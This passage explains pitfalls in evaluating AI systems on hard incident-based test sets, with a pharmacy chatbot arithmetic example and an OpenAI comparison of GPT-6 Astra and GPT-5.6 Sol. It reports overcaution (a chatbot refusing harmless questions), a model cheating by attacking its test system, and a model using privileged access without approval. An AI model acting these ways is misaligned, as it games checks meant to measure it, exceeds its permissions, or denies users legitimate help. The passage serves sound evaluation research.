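Developers can treat progress on such a set as general progress. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that works on long tasks, and says that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a reasonable hope, because training a model to avoid one harmful shortcut may teach it to avoid others.

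A model can fail less often on a hard set without failing less often in typical use. Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, if items were kept because the same model failed them partly by chance. Developers also study the failures in the set and fix those first, sometimes in ways that do little for other cases, and a fix can cause new failures elsewhere.

Suppose the pharmacy makes its chatbot more cautious. Its failure rate on flagged interactions falls from 40% to 20%, but it now refuses some harmless questions, so its failure rate on the other 98,000 rises from 0.5% to 1%. The hard-set failure rate has halved, but total failures have risen from 1,290 to 1,380. The change may still be worthwhile if the flagged failures were the dangerous ones, which is a reason to report severity separately.

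OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on both extremely difficult exercises and simulated everyday work. The difficult exercises involved hacking, and the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. Astra's more serious misaligned actions, such as using privileged access without clear approval, drew about 53% fewer flags than Sol's. The two tests measure different behaviour, so their results don't conflict, but someone who saw only the first might have expected such actions to disappear from everyday work.
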